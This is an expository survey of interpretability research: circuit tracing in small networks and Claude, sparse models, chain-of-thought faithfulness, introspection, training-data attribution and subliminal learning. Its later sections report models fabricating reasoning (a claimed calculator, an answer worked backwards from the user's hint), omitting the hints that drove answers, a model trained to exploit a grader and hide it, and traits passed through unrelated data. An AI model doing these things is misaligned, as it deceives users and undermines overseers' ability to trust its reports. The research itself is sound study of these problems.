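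Researchers have come closest to fully tracing how an answer is produced in a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and to subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more. Clocks add the same way with 12 instead of 113, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 parameters, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, so it had presumably found a general method.

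Nanda worked out the method from the parameters. The network treats each number as an angle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows (its frequency). It does the same for b, then combines the results using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

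This amounts to turning through the first angle and then through the second. The network then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

For example, each hour on an ordinary clock is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 5 means adding angles of 300 and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. Three o'clock scores 1, two and four o'clock score 0.87, and nine o'clock scores −1.

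With 113 positions on the circle, one frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer totals 5, while an answer that is one too high totals about −1.97.

Part of the evidence for this account came from inspecting the network's activations, which rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. More convincing evidence came from altering the network. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values calculated from formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, but the error fell by 70% when the researchers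 kept only those five. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the result (a cosine and a sine for each frequency), the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Nobody taught the network trigonometry, and people don't add by moving around circles at five speeds, yet anyone who remembers the trigonometric identities can follow the method. This is a problem for Fazi's argument that people cannot share an abstraction that a machine formed without human experience. A page of explanation also describes most of what the network's 227,000 parameters do, and the proofs about complexity don't rule out such short explanations.

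Knowing the method also let the researchers detect progress that the network's answers didn't show. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped late in training, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the circuit had been growing since about pass 1,400, alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

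The work took a great deal of manual effort, even though the network had a single task and few enough inputs to check them all. The result also doesn't automatically apply to other networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different design and training choices could lead a similar network to another method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of turning through both angles. The midpoint usually lies in a direction that identifies the sum, but if the points are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The network has to rely on its other frequencies for those pairs, so researchers can tell the methods apart by which pairs cause trouble.

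Researchers have spent several years studying networks that only do modular addition, and they still disagree about how different the networks' methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the methods are variations on one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses the separate question of how the waves emerge reliably from random starting values, and explains it by a "lottery ticket mechanism".

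### Tracing one answer through Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic published an attempt to trace circuits in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in a companion paper:

1. The researchers train a "replacement model", in which up to 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. Each feature reads the data at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and every later one. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. In the largest version for Haiku, about 235 features are active on each token.
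2. For a particular prompt, they measure how far the replacement falls short of the original at each point and add the shortfalls back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did before.
3. They calculate how much each active feature influences each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them. With attention fixed, these influences add up to the later feature's total input. The result is an attribution graph, a map of features and influences running from the prompt to the answer.
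4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. They then group related features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen groups of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The second step makes the replacement's output on that prompt identical to the original's by adding back everything the replacement got wrong. The replacement might still compute that output differently, so the interventions in the last step are needed to connect the graph to the original model.

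In the example of Dallas, Texas and Austin, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which gives some protection against the inscription errors that concern Pafla and colleagues. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the route through "Texas". The model apparently reached the answer both by reasoning and by recalling a memorised association at the same time.

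An experiment with rhyme is better evidence that the method can surprise its users. The researchers gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning.

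### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude's method for small sums is unlike the one taught in schools. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6" and one for "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that combination, which in turn promotes answers ending in 5. The paths meet near the end of the network, and the number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

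The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a neat reason why the network needs such entries. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Write s(a, b) for the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold when the inputs are a and b. Because each input makes its own separate contribution,

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

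Suppose a feature should detect pairs that add up to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature wrongly responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network can't recognise a sum in one step, so it first recognises particular combinations and then pools those with the same result.

Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as it would if both last digits were 9 and its estimate of the sum's size stayed the same. Reversing "ends in 9" should likewise have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the separation into paths better than they support any exact rule for what happens when one path is disrupted.

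The same table entry, for adding 6 and 9, was also active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Tests limited to explicit sums would have missed this use. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This account was partly right, because the model did combine the last digits. But nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1, and the reply left out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its method of adding came from millions of small adjustments that reduced the error, and those adjustments did not depend on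 whether the method matched the explanation. Its explanations imitate training text written by people, who carry the 1, so a user who asks a chatbot how it did a sum may be told how a person would do it.

### How much of the model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, lower than the 35% that Pafla and colleagues cite. Lindsey's team judged for themselves which results were satisfying, and they chose the published cases from among the successes. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

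The replacement model is also a rough copy. For a small 18-layer test model, the best version without corrections had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original had got wrong or had predicted with more than 80% confidence. They don't give the same figure for Haiku, but the normalised error in reproducing the neurons' contributions was 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the smaller model, so the copy of the commercial model was worse.

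Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but could differ greatly many layers later, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing how one group of features affects the next than for tracing a long chain of causes.

The method copies the model's attention without explaining it, which is a bigger gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, Claude answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. This is true but almost useless as an explanation, because it leaves out how the model connected the end of the war with 1945. That step depended on attention, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

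Researchers can also mislabel the features they find. While studying addition, they first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because they had seen it only in ordinary text. They discovered the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test a feature thought to represent flattery or danger so completely, so mistakes about those features are presumably harder to catch.

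### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models of this kind to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had few connections and was less able to combine unrelated functions.

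The researchers wrote 20 simple tests, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each test, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that test. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double. Gao and colleagues checked that this circuit could do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity, and that the network did badly without the circuit.

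They also used a circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model detects opening brackets and averages them over the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with one has 0.1. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02 and it no longer looks nested. The researchers expected the model to get long lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is one of the most persuasive results in the field because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen.

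Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights. They deleted the weights in their sample one at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If deleting a weight raises the average error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

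In OpenAI's sparse model, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable short description of when they matter, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights still had no such description, even though the model was built to be readable. These descriptions also don't explain what a weight does in the cases where it matters.

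Making a model sparse severely reduces its capability. For a model of a given size, setting more parameters to zero makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. OpenAI's researchers have also begun training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, hoping to explain the ordinary models indirectly, but the results are preliminary.

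### Whether several circuits fit the same behaviour

More than one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and pass sensible tests, so the evidence may not identify a single explanation. Critics call this the problem of identifiability.

A network could detect when exactly one of two switches is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It could also check separately for "only the left" and "only the right" and accept either. The two methods give the same answer for all four possible inputs. If the network contains neurons for both, one investigator could switch off everything except the first method's neurons and find that the network still works. Another could do the same with the second method. Each would have found a working circuit but would be wrong to call it the only explanation.

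Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. This ambiguity remained when they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, because more than one algorithm could match the network's internal states.

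Anthropic's tools provide an example in a language model. Given a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks which country goes with Copenhagen, one type of replacement model shows seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, each activating the next. The type Anthropic prefers combines them into a single early step. Its graph is far easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may omit a real process in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other.

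Gao and colleagues ran each circuit alone and also removed it from the complete network, and the removal made performance collapse. This counts against an independent backup, which would have kept the network working. It doesn't show which of two descriptions of the same neurons is better. For that, researchers need an input or an intervention for which the descriptions predict different results, like the opposite points that separate the two methods of clock arithmetic.

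How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two accounts predict the same result for every input and intervention that anyone cares about, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The ambiguity is dangerous when two accounts make the same predictions for everything an auditor has tried but different predictions for something the model will encounter later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Circuits can still be useful, since the bracket circuit did predict a new failure, but success on the original task is weak evidence that a circuit is the right one.

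### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

The chain of thought that a model writes before answering may omit what decided the answer. Many recent models write pages of it, and reading it is much easier than tracing the model's circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues traced cases in which Claude's written steps matched its computation and cases in which they didn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423, so it made up a value. In one version of the problem, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In another, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards: it divided 4 by 5 and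 reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's supposed calculation changed to match. Doing the same in the square-root problem had no such effect, and Claude still got the right answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often written reasoning leaves out something like this. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six types of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or an answer hidden in the data that accompanied the question. They then picked out the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In those cases the hint had very probably caused the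 switch, and the researchers allowed for switches that would have happened by chance.

Claude mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases on average, and R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so length is not a sign of candour. Extra training on difficult problems made disclosure more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

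In another experiment, the team trained a model in artificial settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, its written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, so somebody who relied on that reasoning would have missed almost every case.

A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer without intending to hide anything, and people behave in a similar way. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. As with the sum, a model learns what explanations look like from people who often don't know why they chose something.

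METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hint experiments are limited because a model can adopt a hinted answer in a single step, without writing anything down. When its researchers used clues that took real work to exploit, the models' written reasoning almost always revealed that they were using them. A chain of thought seems to be a poor record of simple influences but a much better one of long calculations that the model can't do without writing them out. Reading it may therefore reveal a good deal about whether a model is carrying out a complicated plan, but very little about whether a subtle bias affected a loan decision.

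These rates come from models released in early 2025 and may be quite different for others. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reduced monitorability.

When a model's own account can't be trusted, tracing can sometimes supply what is missing. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please a flawed automatic grader and to conceal this. One of the grader's supposed quirks was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing the grader's quirks was active in all 100 test prompts formatted as conversations, whatever their subject, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared without that formatting. Suppressing such features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Finding a hidden goal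 that nobody planted is harder, because the researchers in this case knew that the model had one and roughly what it was.

### Whether models can report on their own internal states

Despite the failures so far, some evidence suggests that a model's statements about itself can depend on what happens inside it, rather than being only imitation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and that these are on by default. When a prompt mentions something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them. For the invented name Michael Batkin they stay on, and Claude declines to answer. By changing these features, the researchers could make Claude claim to know something it didn't know. Claude's statement that it doesn't know who somebody is therefore depends on an internal signal, but the signal tracks whether the name is familiar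 rather than whether the model has the facts. As a result, a familiar name can lead Claude to confidently invent an answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly. He recorded a model's activations for a particular word and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Because Lindsey chose the concept, he knew the right answer, which nobody does when a model reports on itself unprompted.

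Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most favourable layer and strength. It tended to miss weaker injections, and very strong ones made it incoherent. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice anything, though this is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A lucky guess is very unlikely, because the model had to name one concept out of a huge number of possibilities. It also had to report the injection before it had written anything that would give the concept away. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up could have noticed from its own replies that it kept mentioning the bridge.

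Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intended and to give a false reason for it. Its answer evidently depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how odd the word looked in the text.

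The 20% rate came from the best conditions found, on a strange task that never arises in normal use. It is good evidence that some reports have an internal cause of the right kind, but it gives little reason to believe any particular report. Detecting that a concept is present is also much easier than knowing how an answer was produced, so a model that detected every injected thought could still wrongly output that it had carried the 1 when adding.

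## Experiments that trace outputs back to training data

Tracing a circuit can show how a model reached an answer, but not why the model has that circuit. The circuit formed during training, so a fuller explanation has to go back to the text or pictures the model learned from. Nobody could read the 33 trillion tokens behind V4-Pro, and it is easy to conclude that the amount of data alone rules such an explanation out. Whether it does depends on what someone wants to find out:

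- where a passage from the output also appears in the training data;
- which training examples caused the output, in the sense that the model would have answered differently without them;
- what general ability the data produced, such as doing arithmetic or writing a sonnet.

A computer can search a very large training set for passages that match a model's output, but finding which examples caused the output is much harder, because it means working out what the model would have done if it had been trained on different data. A general ability may have no particular source, since millions of examples might each have contributed a little.

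### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a set of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a string contained 704 bits. Nothing in one string helped to predict another, so a model could beat chance only by storing what it had seen. If a string could be encoded in 504 bits using a trained model's predictions, for example, the model had stored the other 200. As the researchers added strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using twice as many digits for each parameter raised the limit only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

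Other experiments give different limits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that models saw 1,000 times each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with a different set-up and got about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. The limit depends on the network and the task, but all these estimates are within a factor of five of one another, which is close enough for a rough calculation.

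Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.05% of the data, or one bit for every 520 tokens. The 7 terabyte estimate looks low for so many tokens, and a higher figure would make the share smaller. Compression helps a little, because a model that already predicts English well may need only about 3 bits to specify a typical token. It might then hold nearly 10 billion tokens word for word, or 0.06% of the total.

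That is a tiny share, but it is also the length of almost 100,000 novels. By the same calculation, V4-Pro, a larger model, has space for about 6% of its training tokens. Even if it used its whole capacity for copying, at least 94% of the text could not be stored word for word. This estimate extrapolates from measurements on models with at most 20 million parameters to one 80,000 times larger.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and became better at predicting text it had never seen. One theory is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what many passages have in common. Most sentences a large model writes therefore probably have no single source in its training data.

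However, an average can hide exceptions, such as a licence agreement that appears on thousands of websites, which a model has far more chances to memorize than a blog post that appears once. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data, but real training sets always contain some, so we can learn little from their results about how much repeated text a commercial model can recite.

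They also tested whether someone with only the finished model can tell if it was trained on a given passage. The usual method is to guess that it was if the model assigns the passage a high probability. For a model the size of GPT-2 XL trained on 19 million short passages, this method scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 171 million passages, the score fell to 0.55. Even this larger training set has only about 7 tokens per parameter, compared with about 21 for V4-Pro and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter model. To tell whether a model was trained on an ordinary passage, investigators therefore usually need the training data as well as the model.

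### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with their parameters. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this data for passages that match a model's reply word for word. For the largest model, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

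The tool is fast because the institute sorted the data in advance. The sorted data works like a dictionary in which every position in the training data starts its own entry, with the entries in alphabetical order. To find the longest match for part of a reply, the program looks up where that part would belong. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it. The program does this for every starting point in the reply, keeps the matches with the longest and rarest combinations of words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds for a reply of about 450 tokens, so the amount of data doesn't prevent people from finding matching passages.

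Liu and colleagues warn that training text that matches a model's output didn't necessarily cause it. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem that involved the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same line of working in the training data. OLMo may have memorised that line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of others and would have written the same thing without it. Morris and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested whether models could complete a passage exactly from its first half. With enough training data, the models completed passages they had never seen about as often as ones they had.

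The tool can also miss a real cause. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that also occurred in many unrelated programs. The tool would presumably miss the source of a paraphrased article for the same reason.

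### Estimating which examples mattered

The obvious way to find out whether an example caused an output is to train the model again without it, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

1. Choose an output and record ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it.
2. Imagine training the model again with one example, z, counting slightly more than before. Call the extra weight ε.
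3. Estimate how the parameters would shift. For each unit of ε, the shift is −H⁻¹g. Here g is the list of slopes of the error on z, one per parameter, and H is a table showing how each slope of the total error changes when each parameter changes.
4. Multiply each parameter's shift by the slope of ln p for that parameter, and add up the results. The total is the influence of z on the output.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single parameter, w, and always outputs its value. Training minimises the average of ½(w − x)² over the examples 2, 4 and 9, so the best w is their average, 5. At w = 5, the slope for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature H is 1, so w shifts by 4 for each unit of extra weight on that example. If the 9 counted as 1.1 examples, its weight would rise by 0.1/3, and the formula predicts an output of 5.133. Retraining gives 5.129. For removing the 9, the formula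 predicts 3.67, but retraining gives 3. The estimate is very close for small changes in weight but much less accurate for large ones.

Language models make the formula even harder to apply. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, ignores connections between layers and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but training of large models stops before that point. Researchers still have to calculate slopes for every training example they consider.

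Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first study to use influence functions on language models of 810 million parameters or more. It found that as models grew, the most influential passages were more often related to the output by theme than by wording. That fits the idea that larger models learn more general patterns, which a search for matching words would miss. But the researchers checked their estimates against a more careful calculation of how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment, not by retraining the models from scratch. They also studied only models that had not yet been trained to be assistants, and these were smaller than the assistant whose replies they were trying to explain. The results therefore concerned what such an assistant might have been able to say before that training, rather than why it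 gave one reply instead of another.

The methods have improved since then, but less than one might hope. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025), EK-FAC offered the best balance of accuracy and efficiency, while one competitor gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per comparison. That test used a model with fewer than 2 million parameters. Programmers can now use ready-made software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) for larger models. However, Liu and colleagues still considered influence functions impractical for training data as large as OLMo's, so they searched for matching words instead.

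Accuracy is the more serious problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in several recent studies of language models, influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting training examples. An influence score can therefore give researchers a reason to run an experiment, but it can't replace the experiment.

It is also unclear what counts as a correct attribution. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which a method has to find the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The test gives credit for texts that express the same fact, but the model may have learned it from other texts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution methods should show their value by helping developers choose training data, and that their special contribution is to explain why some data work. It adds that the examples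 that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

### A theory that predicts individual pictures

Researchers can explain the new outputs of one family of image generators directly from the training data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly would never produce anything new.

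Estimating the noise in a picture amounts to guessing what the picture looked like without it. If the training pictures are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is a noisy picture, the best possible guess is an average of the training pictures in which each xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and |y − xᵢ|² is the squared difference between the two pictures (this leaves out some rescaling). Suppose there are only two training pictures, each a single pixel, with black as −1 and white as 1. When the noisy pixel is 0.2 and σ is 1, white has a weight of 0.60, so the pixel moves slightly towards white. By the time the pixel reaches 0.5 and σ has fallen to 0.5, white has a weight of 0.98. As the pixel gets closer to a training picture, that picture's weight rises and pulls the pixel closer still, until the pixel is an exact copy.

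Real models usually don't end up with copies of training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two limits on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Each pixel's update depends only on its neighbourhood, and the network mostly treats all parts of the picture alike. They worked out the best possible guess under those limits. The formula is almost the same, but it compares small patches instead of whole pictures. Each patch moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any training picture and almost any position. Distant parts of the picture can follow different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

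Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Any black-and-white picture is possible if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. A black stripe three pixels wide on a white background qualifies, but a single black pixel does not. Two training pictures can therefore produce an enormous number of new ones, and anyone can explain why each is allowed.

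To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used four sets of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. For the best-predicted network on each set, they report a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, though some of their detailed results are nearer 0.90. The formula needed no training. They took only the size of the neighbourhood at each stage from the trained networks, and this size shrinks as the picture becomes clearer.

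The theory also explains why the trained networks generated some trousers with three legs. In the late stages, a pixel's neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes leg or background without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. The formula predicted these mistakes picture by picture.

This is the best evidence that people can understand a generative model even when it is trained on a large amount of data. The theory explained new outputs without anyone having to label neurons. Because the training pictures appear in the formula, someone could also calculate how deleting one would change the output, without retraining the model. Influence functions can only approximate this causal effect, which the theory gives directly in this case.

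The fit is worse for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. On 100 pictures from one such network, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies. Often the network seemed to cut a recognisable object out of the predicted mosaic, and sometimes its picture looked nothing like the prediction. Attention is standard in the generators people use, which also take written prompts and work on compressed versions of pictures. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work. Their result shows that one simple kind of diffusion model can be understood in great detail, and gives some reason to hope that others can be too.

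### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on language models give much stronger support to the opposite view. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment on open-weight models:

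1. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these replies. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

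Training a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves raised how often it named wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Whether the teacher's preference is positive or negative can also affect the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher had a strong preference for it, and in 3% when the teacher had a strong dislike of it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

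Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. They removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student model trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In a version where the student reached 44.1%, a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%.

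They also tested the student on predicting the outputs of a small network with random parameters, a task that could not have been learned from any web page. The student was trained on word lists and other unrelated text. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student also learned the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative words. When it learned only from the words the teacher had picked, it got the answer format right but explained none of the variation.

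### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose its output on number tasks is a + b and its preference for wolves is b. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises b to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. A student with the same starting point is then trained to output 1 on number tasks. This raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for wolves, although no training example mentioned them. A different model's output on number tasks might depend on a and some other parameter, in which case the same training would leave b unchanged.

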